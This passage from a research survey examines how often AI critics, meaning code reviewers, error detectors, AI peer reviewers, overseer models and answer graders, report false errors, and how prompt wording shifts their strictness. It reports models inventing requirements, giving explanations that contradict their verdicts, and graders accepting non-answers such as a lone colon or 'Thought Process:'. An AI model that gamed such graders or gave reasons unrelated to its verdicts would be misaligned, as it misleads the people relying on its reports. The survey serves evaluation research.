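The rise in GPT-4o's wrong rejection rate is far too large to be noise, and it was just as steep on MBPP, from 35.9% to 74.1% to 87.9%. The longer prompts did help catch a few more bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 buggy programs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest. But its wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451, so it rejected about 14 more correct programs for each extra bug it caught, and that ratio would be higher where bugs are rarer.

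The evidence for the other models is more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a smaller rise, from 26.2% to 36.0%, but its two results for the longest prompt differ by ten points, about as much as the whole rise. Gemini's rise disappears in the second set of results. Both sets used the same prompt at temperature 0, so it isn't clear why they differ. A ten-point change in this experiment is therefore weak evidence.

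Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient when it was asked to explain its verdicts. It rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks, and the share of buggy programs it accepted on HumanEval rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. So asking for an explanation doesn't reliably make a model harsher. Also asking for a fix pushed Mistral's false positive rate above its original level on every benchmark. The full prompt, which includes the request for a fix, had a more consistent effect across models. In the first set of results, it produced more false positives than the yes-or-no prompt for every model on every benchmark, and in the second set it did so for every model except Gemini.

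The explanations can't have caused the rejections, because the prompts had GPT-4o give its verdict first. The request must have changed the verdict, perhaps because a prompt that mentions repairs implies that something needs repairing. Jin and Chen point out that a longer prompt may also suggest a stricter standard, such as best practice instead of bare correctness. They tried only one wording of each prompt, so they can't separate these possible causes.

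GPT-4o's explanations sometimes contradicted its verdicts, which is consistent with the model reaching a verdict first and producing reasons afterward. An evaluator model found 61 such cases. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected a program and then explained why the program was correct. Gemini mostly did the opposite, accepting a program and then describing defects in it.

Even with the yes-or-no prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of HumanEval's correct programs, so the longer prompts don't explain all of the false rejections.

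### The faults that models claimed to see

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the main reason the model gave. Four reasons account for 87% of them. The table illustrates each with a made-up complaint about a correct function that adds up the even numbers in a list.

| Reason | Share of wrong rejections | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague logic error | 48.2% | "The function does not compute the total correctly", with no input on which it fails |
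| Invented requirement | 14.1% | "The function should ignore negative numbers", which the task never says |
| False boundary error | 13.2% | "The loop stops before the last number", when it doesn't |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | "The function should add the numbers in even positions" |

Most of these false positives were hallucinated faults. Only a small share were nitpicks about speed, style or rounding, so telling the models not to nitpick would probably have removed few false positives. The longest prompt already told the models to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, and it still produced the most false positives for most of the models.

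The most common complaint from all five models was that the logic was wrong, without details, with counts ranging from 220 cases for Gemini to 527 for Llama 3.1 8B. This complaint is also the most awkward to deal with because it gives a programmer nothing to run. A programmer can test a more specific claim, such as that a loop stops too early, in seconds.

Jin and Chen suggest that the models falsely report boundary errors because they have learned that such mistakes are common in real code and treat that as evidence that the program under review contains one. This seems plausible, and it would explain why the claims are so specific yet wrong.

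Some of the requirements labeled as invented may be defensible. The task descriptions are short, and some presumably leave cases open, as many of the descriptions in Dong's tests did. As Jin and Chen acknowledge, a model may then reject the reference program because it has settled on another reasonable reading. The true false positive rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the measured ones. This ambiguity can't explain the effect of the prompts, though, because the descriptions stayed the same under all three.

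### Do newer models behave the same way?

All five of these models are old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and GPT-4o, which shows the clearest effect, came out in May 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the three-prompt comparison on models released in 2026.

The closest test of this question is *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models looked for security flaws. The main test set pairs each of 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions with a harmless counterpart. One prompt asked the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and another asked it to identify potential violations.

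Asking for violations raised recall by 19.6 percentage points on average and the false positive rate by 18.3. The newer commercial models moved less than most of the open ones, but for them the change was a poor bargain:

- GPT 5.2 gained 11.5 points of recall for 13.8 points of false positives.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 16.9 for 23.4.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.6 for 7.6.

These gaps are differences between two slanted prompts, so part of each could arise because asking the model to verify compliance made it more lenient. Shahriar and colleagues therefore also ran a neutral prompt. Compared with that prompt, asking for violations raised recall in all eight models, and in seven of them it raised the false positive rate by more than recall. Models also often switched their verdict from safe to vulnerable without being able to name the actual flaw, so some of the extra recall consists of right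 verdicts with wrong reasons.

A second pair of prompts kept the task the same and changed only a sentence about consequences. One version warned that missing a vulnerability could lead to a security breach. The other said that correctly identifying safe code avoids delays from false alarms. Recall differed by 25 points on average between the two versions, almost entirely because the sentence about false alarms lowered it 25 points below the neutral prompt. The warning about a breach changed almost nothing. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate a security review with the danger of missing something, so the warning adds little. If so, a critic with a neutral prompt may already flag problems almost as readily as a warning could make it.

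Late-2026 models struggle to tell sound code from faulty code when the pieces are larger. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 whether finished changes to real software projects were correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Cuadron and Gupta did not test how the request was worded, but rewording would do little for a critic this insensitive, because a stricter prompt would make it reject more sound code and more faulty code almost equally.

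### Telling a model how many errors to find

A cruder way to pressure a model is to tell it how many errors there are. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) built a benchmark called ErrorBench from 123 four-sentence passages by learners of English. A human annotator had marked between three and seven grammatical errors in each. Yang gave each passage to six models under five prompts. One prompt asked whether the text had any errors, and one stated that it did. The other three stated a number of errors, which was the annotator's count, two more, or two fewer.

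The highest and lowest stated numbers differ by four, and switching between them changed the number of errors that the GPT and Claude models reported by almost four.

| Model | Change in reported errors when the stated number rose by four | Change when the prompt merely said that errors exist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.7 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.3 | +0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.5 | −0.2 |
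| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The second column compares telling the model that errors exist with only asking whether there are any. The changes are small, and Yang could distinguish them from zero only for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In one passage, the annotator had marked four errors: "problem" for "problems", "theirselves" for "themselves", "lowly" for "badly", and a missing "this". When asked whether there were errors, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". When told there were exactly six, it reported "theirselves" again and added five complaints that matched none of the other marked errors. Four were about spaces before punctuation marks, and the fifth was about an article before "depression". Recall stayed at one error in four, while precision fell from 100% to 17%.

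Yang describes the spaces as nonexistent, but they may have been in the text the models saw. The annotation files for these essays put a space before each punctuation mark, and GPT-4o quoted the text that way in its complaints. Claude Haiku 4.5 also complained about odd spacing in another passage, without being given a number of errors. If the spaces were there, the four complaints were nitpicks about formatting rather than hallucinated faults. Either way, GPT-4o did not mention spacing until it had to list six errors, and it still missed three real ones.

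Telling a model that a passage contains few errors makes it report fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in a passage where the annotator had marked four, but only two when the prompt said there were two.

These models seem to treat the number as a quota rather than become more critical. The clearest example is GPT-5.4, which reported about 12 errors per passage when given no number, while the annotator had marked about five. When given a number two above the annotator's count, it reported about five fewer errors than it did without one.

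Even telling the models the true number of errors didn't help them much in finding the right ones. In a follow-up on 83 passages, Yang asked the models for corrected text and compared their individual corrections with those of two annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, giving the true count raised the score for agreement on the number of errors by 0.22, but raised the score for the corrections themselves by only 0.04. Anyone who judges a critic by how many faults it reports could mistake this small gain in finding errors for a large one.

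The Gemini models reported two to three fewer errors than the annotator under every prompt. Their steadiness therefore isn't necessarily a strength, since they may tend to underreport errors whatever number the prompt contains.

Every passage in ErrorBench had at least three errors, so the statement that errors exist was always true, and the benchmark can't measure false positives on clean text. A model told that a clean passage contains errors might invent one. The same could happen when a reviewer asks a model to find the bugs in code that has none.

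### Adding a rule and reframing the task

Dong changed an auditor's instructions in two experiments, with opposite results. Both included correct programs, so they show how each change affected both recall and false positives.

The first change added a rule to the auditor's rulebook to find what the visible tests do not cover. The rule was sensible because every defective program in that study had already passed the visible tests. Over eight readings, it raised GPT-5.6 Terra's recall from 30.0% to 60.9%, but it also raised the share of correct programs flagged from 16.0% to 36.7%. A single reading flagged 23.6% of the correct programs with the rule, compared with about 4.5% without it. CrossAudit, the system under test, doesn't ship with the rule because of these added false positives.

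At these rates, applying the rule to all 1,020 programs in the study would catch 34 more defective programs and wrongly flag about 190 more correct ones. Precision would fall only slightly, from 18% to 17%. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a missed bug would do, so a team writing pacemaker software might gladly accept them, while a team building an internal dashboard probably wouldn't.

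The rule had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where with four readings recall rose by 20.9 points and false positives rose by 8.0 points. Adding a different rule, on how to grade the severity of findings, produced no clear improvement in that model's recall (0.9 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 4.5). So the effect seems to depend on the rule's content and not just on the rulebook being longer.

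In a smaller experiment, Dong also checked whether the extra flags led to better code. After one round of revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 points higher with the rule than without it. The interval runs from −0.9 to 12.1, so the benefit is unproven.

The second change concerned the scientific code mentioned earlier. Each program carried out one step of a larger research problem, but the original task text opened with the whole problem. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings, and some of its objections were that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the text to name the step's function as the thing to deliver, moved the description of the larger problem to the end and marked it as background. With the new text, the model flagged 36.0% of the same correct programs.

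Recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. This drop is less certain than the drop in false positives, because the defective programs came from only 30 problems and a test that accounts for this gives p = 0.06. Some of the lost recall may not matter, if the auditor had rejected those defective programs only because they didn't solve the whole problem.

Many programs did fail to meet the requirement the auditor was given, so it did not invent all of those faults. The requirement itself was wrong. The fix in such cases is to describe the task more accurately, rather than to tell the critic to be less strict.

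### Showing a critic how the work was checked

A critic can also become harsher without being asked to look harder. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment in which an AI overseer read a recommendation together with an account of how another model had checked it. A confident account made the overseer harsher, although many people worry that it would lead an overseer to approve bad work.

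Chen and colleagues built 19 restaurant recommendation tasks and ran them on five models, three times in each condition. In one task, a user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service, within a budget. The overseer saw four restaurants, seven extracts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either met all the criteria or failed exactly one. The extracts always included the one needed to identify the wrong choice.

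The explanation of how a recommendation had been checked came in four versions. The first omitted the explanation, the second summarized the checking in four steps, and the third went through each criterion in more detail. The fourth added a claim that one specific criterion had been re-examined, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. The table shows how often each model rejected a correct recommendation when the reviews did not identify the restaurant.

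| Model | No account | Fullest account |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |

Recall stayed between 99% and 100% throughout, and in 98% of the hits the overseer correctly named the criterion that the recommendation had broken. The two Claude models showed only small rises, which could be due to chance.

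With unlabelled reviews, many of these rejections are understandable. Suppose the assistant correctly recommends Le Sel. The overseer has some reason to hesitate if it sees a complaint about an overpriced meal and doesn't know that it concerns another restaurant, Chateau West. A long argument that the budget is fine may only draw attention to the apparent conflict. In about 60% of the wrong rejections in this condition, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant the evidence described, which was true.

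Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each review labelled by restaurant, which is a fairer measure of overcriticism. With the fullest account, the false positive rate fell from 96% to 65% for qwen3-next-80b, from 75% to 54% for minimax-m2.5, and from 58% to 30% for gemma-3-27b. The complaint about unidentifiable evidence disappeared. But longer accounts still made all three models harsher. For example, the rate for qwen3-next-80b rose from 25% with no account to 65% with the fullest.

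In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the overseer rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed that it met some criterion. A longer account makes more claims, so an overseer that insists on confirming every claim has more reasons to reject. Length alone seems a weaker explanation, because the fourth version was longer than the third but produced no more false positives overall.

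The most overcritical model's confidence scores also gave no useful warning of its mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100, qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 points less confident when it made the same mistake.

The study used only 19 tasks, all about restaurants, so its exact rates may not apply to other work. The two steady models also come from the same developer, so the study can't show whether they were steady because of greater capability, different training or something else.

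### Criterion or sensitivity?

The table gives sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) for the experiments that report both rates. The values for GPT-4o and the two auditor experiments are calculated from the published figures, with the usual small correction for GPT-4o's perfect recall. The overseer values come from Chen and colleagues and cover all five models together on unlabelled reviews.

| Experiment | Condition | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
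|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on HumanEval | Yes or no only | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.56 | −0.65 |
| | With explanation | 100% | 58.5% | 2.53 | −1.48 |
| | With explanation and fix | 100% | 73.2% | 2.13 | −1.68 |
| Auditor, short programs | Original rulebook | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | One rule added | 60.9% | 36.7% | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Auditor, scientific code | Whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% | 0.67 | −0.82 |
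| | One step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% | 0.97 | −0.12 |
| Five overseers | No account | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| | Step-by-step account | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

The added rule is the clearest case of a change in how readily a model reports problems (its criterion) rather than in how well it tells real problems from false ones (d′). The hit rate and false-positive rate had plenty of room to rise, and both did, while d′ changed by less than the likely error. The results of Shahriar and colleagues follow the same pattern, with recall and false positives rising by nearly equal amounts. Asking for an explanation also moved GPT-4o's criterion a long way without changing its d′.

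Reframing the scientific task also shifted the criterion, towards leniency, and may have improved sensitivity. An improvement would make sense, because the auditor now had information about what the code was for. But with so few programs, the gain of 0.3 in d′ could be due to chance.

GPT-4o's d′ fell from 2.53 to 2.13 when the prompt also asked for a fix, but this may not reflect a loss of sensitivity. GPT-4o had already rejected every buggy program, so its recall couldn't rise, and any additional false positive would lower the calculated d′, whatever its cause. The overseer study has the same weakness, since no overseer missed a wrong recommendation once the account was detailed. Settling the question in either case would require faults hard enough that the critics sometimes missed them.

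Llama 3.1 8B on QuixBugs is the best candidate for a real loss of sensitivity. With the yes-or-no prompt, it rejected 72.5% of the buggy programs and 52.5% of the correct ones. With the longest prompt, it rejected 70.0% of the buggy programs and 77.5% of the correct ones, which is slightly worse than chance. But QuixBugs is small, and the model's d′ fell much less on the other two benchmarks.

The value of a stricter instruction therefore depends largely on how many faults the critic misses without it. Dong's auditor missed 70% of the defective programs, so the added rule at least increased recall greatly. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o missed only four of HumanEval's buggy programs, so the longer prompts could add almost nothing except false positives.

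## How many of the errors that AI referees report in research papers are real?

When people checked the errors that a GPT-5 tool reported in published AI papers, they confirmed 83% of them. They judged only 27% of all the reported errors to be both real and substantive, meaning the error could change a result or mislead a typical reader. Other tests have produced figures from 6% to 99%, partly because the models have improved and partly because researchers counted different things as false.

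These figures concern claims of error, such as "the sign in equation 7 is wrong", which are true or false. A referee can also ask for too much extra work, such as an experiment on two more datasets, or give a harsh score. These aren't false positives unless they are based on a false claim about the paper.

### What inserted errors can show

Researchers test AI referees in two main ways. One is to insert known errors into papers, which measures recall much better than false positives. The other is to run the referee on real papers and have the authors or other experts check each objection. That measures precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain.

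*FLAWS* contains 713 inserted errors, each designed to undermine a main claim of a machine-learning paper. A model flags up to ten passages as erroneous, and it succeeds if any of them matches the inserted error. GPT-5 did best, succeeding 19.2% of the time when only its top three passages counted and 39.1% when all ten did. Its recall on ordinary mistakes is probably higher, because the researchers discarded an error if the model that inserted it could find it again.

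*FLAWS* can't measure false positives. It has no clean copies of the papers, and nobody judges the flagged passages that don't match the inserted error. A model that returned one right passage and nine invented complaints would get full marks. GPT-5's score doubles with ten passages instead of three, but the benchmark doesn't show how many false reports came with the gain.

Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, as planted bugs were in Dong's tests. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested their reviewing system, MLR, on papers into which a model had written contradictions. With four reviews per paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it identified that error in only 16% of cases, or 26% under a looser matching standard. MLR was designed for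 machine learning and most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, which may explain part of the gap. Raters also found that 34% of a sample of 50 inserted contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them, which may have made them easier to spot.

### Papers whose authors had admitted an error

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real errors from 83 papers whose authors had acknowledged a mistake. Its benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. In May 2025, the best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors (recall), and only 6.1% of its reports matched a listed error (precision). No other model exceeded 10.1% recall or 3.2% precision.

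The 6.1% is a lower bound on precision, because any reported error that wasn't on the list counted as false. Son and colleagues thought that real but unlisted errors were very rare. They had experts read o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports on a few withdrawn papers, and the experts found only one such error, a surface area given in the wrong unit.

Some of the false reports came from misreading. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M that the chemists used. The first figure was for the final mixture, and the second was for the acid before they added it. In a mathematics paper with a fatal gap in its core arguments, both models reported problems only in Section 3, the one part that the gap didn't affect.

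*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested five models on 245 withdrawn papers, letting each model report up to five critical problems per paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then judged whether each reported problem was real. The last three columns show precision, averaged over papers.

| Model | Found the admitted error | Precision, both judges agreeing | Precision, Gemini as judge | Precision, o3 as judge |
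|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | 29.5% | 55.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 35.2% | 70.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 23.3% | 46.4% | 29.8% |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 26.7% | 48.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 47.5% |

No person checked these judgements, and the judges disagree so much that the precision figures are unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 71% of its own reports, while o3 accepted 40% of the same ones. Precision for fatal errors would be lower on ordinary papers, where such errors are rarer.

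Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too lenient. It reported no problems in 64.9% of the papers, although every one had an error serious enough for its authors to withdraw it.

### A GPT-5 checker on published AI papers

The 83% figure comes from *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which ran a checker on 2,500 papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or inconsistent numbers, and ignored novelty and writing quality. A second GPT-5 call then removed reports it judged false. The checker still reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

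To estimate precision, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had reported a possibly substantive mistake. They divided the papers among themselves, examined all 316 reports and confirmed 263 (83%). This is much better evidence than having another model check the reports, but the researchers had built the tool themselves. Their sample also excluded papers without a possibly substantive report, which make up roughly two thirds to three quarters of the total. If the 83% holds for those papers too, an average paper gets about four correct reports and 0.8 false ones.

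The result also casts doubt on the assumption that SPOT's lists are nearly complete. SPOT lists about 1.1 errors per paper. A checker that reported 4.7 errors per paper and found every listed one would have a measured precision of about 23% on SPOT, even if all its other reports were correct.

Many of the confirmed mistakes were small. For example, one paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others were serious, including an invalid step in a paper on optimal control that undermined three of its four main theoretical results. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the researchers rated 86 as substantive and the checker rated 76, and they agreed on 62 of these. The checker therefore overrated 14 mistakes and underrated 24, so exaggeration was a milder problem here than in the security reports sent to curl's maintainers.

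The checker also proposed corrections for 207 confirmed mistakes, but about a quarter of the corrections were wrong or inadequate. An author who accepts a correct report may therefore introduce a new error by applying the suggested fix.

Recall was lower. The researchers inserted 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average.

### Twelve reviewers on 30 preprints

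*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured error detection and false reports on the same papers. The study used four versions of each of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. One version was unedited, and the other three each contained up to four inserted errors, each of a different type, for a total of 357 errors.

The table shows how often reviewers caught subtle, clear and blatant errors, in that order. It pools the results of all the reviewers except two that found almost nothing.

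| Type of error | Example | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A paper cites a known upper limit on proton energy as a lower limit | 9% / 13% / 24% | 22% / 31% / 52% |
| Numerics | The abstract has 140 galaxies and the body has 14 | 54% / 59% / 72% | 57% / 70% / 71% |
| Mathematics | A product replaces a sum | 47% / 40% / 59% | 55% / 59% / 64% |
| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | 54% / 41% / 69% | 71% / 45% / 81% |

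The general errors don't follow the expected order because the subtle ones were mostly typos, which are easier to spot than a clear error such as a mismatch between the methods and the results.

Citation errors were hard to find because spotting them often requires reading the cited paper. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, always tries to download the cited papers it checks. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system in the main comparison caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also have downloaded the papers but never did.

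The next table compares Skepthical with three models and Claude Code. The shortest prompt was just a request for a referee report. A 471-word checklist listed the four types of error, and the full instructions were almost 6,000 words long. "False" is the share of a reviewer's objections to the unedited papers that the judges considered clearly false.

| Reviewer | Prompt | Astrophysics: detected | Astrophysics: false | Machine learning: detected | Machine learning: false |
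|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| | Checklist | 52.5% | 19.3% | 65.9% | 10.9% |
| | Full | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| | Checklist | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| | Full | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| | Checklist | 20.9% | 27.3% | 48.9% | 21.4% |
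| | Full | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8% | 7.4% | 34.4% | 7.4% |
| | Checklist | 53.1% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| | Full | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

The other three systems were public reviewers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the researchers ran only on astrophysics, detected 40.7% of the errors. The other two, small models trained for reviewing, detected less than 3% in either field and had the highest shares of false objections.

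The researchers' conclusion that the false share is below 10% for most systems is true of the twelve in their main comparison, but not of the checklist, which they tested separately. With the checklist, every reviewer's false share was above 10% in both fields. In astrophysics it was 17% to 27%, and most of the increase came from objections to mathematics. Asking critics to look harder has a similar effect, although with the checklist detection also rose a good deal.

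The share of objections that are false can rise even as the number of false objections falls. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 objections with the one-sentence prompt, of which 12 were false, and 69 with the full instructions, of which nine were false. The share rose from 9% to 13% because the full instructions mainly removed general objections, which were rarely wrong.

### What the clean copies were

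The clean copies were the preprints as posted, and nobody had certified them as free of errors. The researchers therefore had each objection to a clean copy judged, rather than counting them all as false. This is sensible, given how many real mistakes Bianchi and colleagues found in papers that had already passed peer review, but it means the reported shares of false objections are only as accurate as the judging.

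The judging was probably lenient. GPT-4.1 first picked out the clear objections in each review and left out tentative ones. The judges could then call an objection real, false or ambiguous, and only the clearly false ones count towards the false share. Counting only the objections judged real would make the reviewers look less accurate. These shares also don't show that the newer reviewers are more precise than Bianchi and colleagues' checker, because all of that checker's unconfirmed reports counted as false.

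The model judges also disagreed often about general objections, where the correlation between pairs of judges was between 0.32 and 0.58. It was 0.90 or more when they decided whether a review had caught an inserted error. A person checked 132 of the decisions about inserted errors, all on one paper, and agreed with 127. Nobody checked the decisions about false objections in this way.

### Why objections to mathematics are so often false

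Half of the false objections in both fields were about mathematics. Across the stronger systems, the judges rejected 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but 3% of general ones.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers judged each type. Software can show that a claim about an equation is false, whereas a panel of models may be less likely to label a complaint about an unclear method clearly false. The researchers checked mathematical objections with Skepthical's own module, which turns a claim into code and runs it through an algebra program. The module could reject a correct objection by mistranslating it. Some of Skepthical's mathematical objections had also already passed through the same module, so its low share of false objections is weaker evidence of its accuracy.

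Reading errors are another likely cause. Bianchi and colleagues found that most of their checker's false reports came from unusual notation or from faulty conversion of the PDF into text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root, turning a correct rate of 1/√n into 1/n, and the checker reported the rate as wrong. In another, a paper defined Z as a vector of probabilities and the checker reported that it wasn't one, perhaps because that letter usually stands for something else. A lost symbol matters much more in a formula than in prose, so these mistakes would occur mainly in mathematics.

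Models can also report false errors because they lack specialised knowledge. In one of its false reports in SPOT, o3 rejected a correct use of a theorem from number theory. Son and colleagues suggest that the theorem rarely appears online in the form the paper used. Newer models probably make such mistakes less often because they are far better at mathematics than o3, but this won't help if a model receives the wrong formula.

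### What authors say about AI reviews

In a 2025 trial, the AI conference AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which authors and committee members rated statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

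| Statement about the review | Average for AI reviews minus average for human reviews |
|---|---|
| It identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| It overemphasises minor issues | +0.38 |
| It contains technical errors itself | +0.22 |
| It makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors but also made more errors themselves. Nitpicking bothered them more than false claims did. In the written comments, nitpicking and poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance were among the most common complaints. Some people also mentioned misread equations and tables.

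The survey can't show how many objections were wrong, since respondents gave their impression of the whole review and nobody checked the individual claims. Only 575 of the responses about AI reviews came from authors, so they cover at most 2.5% of the papers, and authors with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Committee members also did not find the reviews consistently too critical. About half (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed.

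Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on 783 inserted errors. It caught 63.9%, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. They didn't measure whether the extra detections came with more false objections.

Teo and colleagues asked researchers to upload their own manuscripts to MLR and mark individual comments as right or wrong. Across 38 sessions, the researchers accepted 92% of the strengths it listed but only 68% of the weaknesses (56 of 82). They accepted 78% of its suggested tasks, which are the closest thing in the study to requests for more work.

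Authors rejected 32% of the weaknesses, but the share that were false is probably lower, because authors have a reason to reject criticism of their own work. They tended to rate more critical reviews as less helpful, though the correlation was weak (−0.29) and could be due to chance with so few sessions. But authors also know their work better than anyone and can spot a misreading at once.

Although authors often rejected MLR's criticisms, its scores were, if anything, too generous. It gave an average of 6.4 out of 10, where 6 means "weak accept", to 50 papers that conferences had rejected. Some of those papers may have been close to acceptance.

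## Are automated graders too harsh or too lenient?

Automated graders can be too harsh or too lenient, depending mostly on the kind of grader and the work it marks. Programs that use fixed rules to compare answers with a key are usually too harsh, because they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Language models are more often too lenient, though a few strong ones reject a fifth or more of valid proofs. When models mark essays, they score weak essays too high and strong essays too low.

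### Final answers

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. It isn't a language model, but AI developers use both to reward right answers during training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four rule-based checkers on 4,990 known answers, mostly from mathematics datasets. Xin rewrote each answer in ways that can't change its meaning and gave the checkers the new version. Any rejection was therefore certain to be an error, and nobody had to judge individual cases.

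| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | No verdict returned |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The best and worst checkers differ by 41 points. The bottom two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different verdicts on half of the answers. Most failures were trivial. In Math-Verify's setting for LaTeX, the usual language for typesetting formulas, 93% of failures came from spaces and punctuation. For example, it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

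The gap is probably smaller than 41 points in ordinary use. Xin made up 2,000 of the answers to cover rare forms, and without them the gap is 31 points. Each checker was also scored only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the four weren't tested on quite the same inputs.

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. It allows a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller.

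Tests on real model answers give similar results. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three popular checkers on answers from several models and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were right. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of the right ones on average, and 22% on the hardest mathematics dataset. A checker might reject "3 hours" when the answer key has "180 minutes". The checkers rejected more of the right answers from stronger models, probably because those models solve problems whose answers are longer and more complicated.

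The share of rejections that are wrong can be much higher than the share of right answers that are rejected. In the audit mentioned earlier, from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), 38.5% of rejected answers were right. This is compatible with a checker rejecting 14% of right answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the checker rejects 14% of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones. It then makes about 31 rejections, and 36% of them are wrong.

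Language models can recognise that two differently written answers are equal, but they bring errors of their own. Gupta and Joshi report these rates from studies in their survey:

| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 benchmark | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 benchmark | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other test sets | 39.2% | 2.0% |

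On the same benchmark, the language model wrongly rejected more correct answers than the rules did, and wrongly accepted more incorrect ones. AceMath-7B-RM, whose scores are meant for training other models, was far too harsh, so not every model-based grader is lenient.

Some graders also accept responses that contain no answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers submitted single symbols, such as a colon, and stock openings, such as "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of these on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6%. Both models are old, and newer ones may accept fewer.

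### Proofs

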